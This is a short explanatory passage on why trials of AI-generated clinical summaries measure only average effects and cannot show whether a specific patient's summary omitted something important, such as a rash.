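Even a large trial with real users and a real outcome measures only the average effect of a system. Suppose clinicians make the right decision in 70% of cases without a model's summaries and 80% with them. The summaries may have corrected 10% of the decisions and made none wrong, or corrected 30% and made 20% wrong. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because a clinician who has decided a case under one condition can't decide it afresh under the other.

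Separate results for each ward or type of decision would help the hospital decide where to use the system. They might show, for example, that the summaries help with chronic conditions but not with prescribing. But even if the summaries help with prescribing on average, the clinician considering the new drug can't learn from the trial whether her patient's summary has left out a rash.
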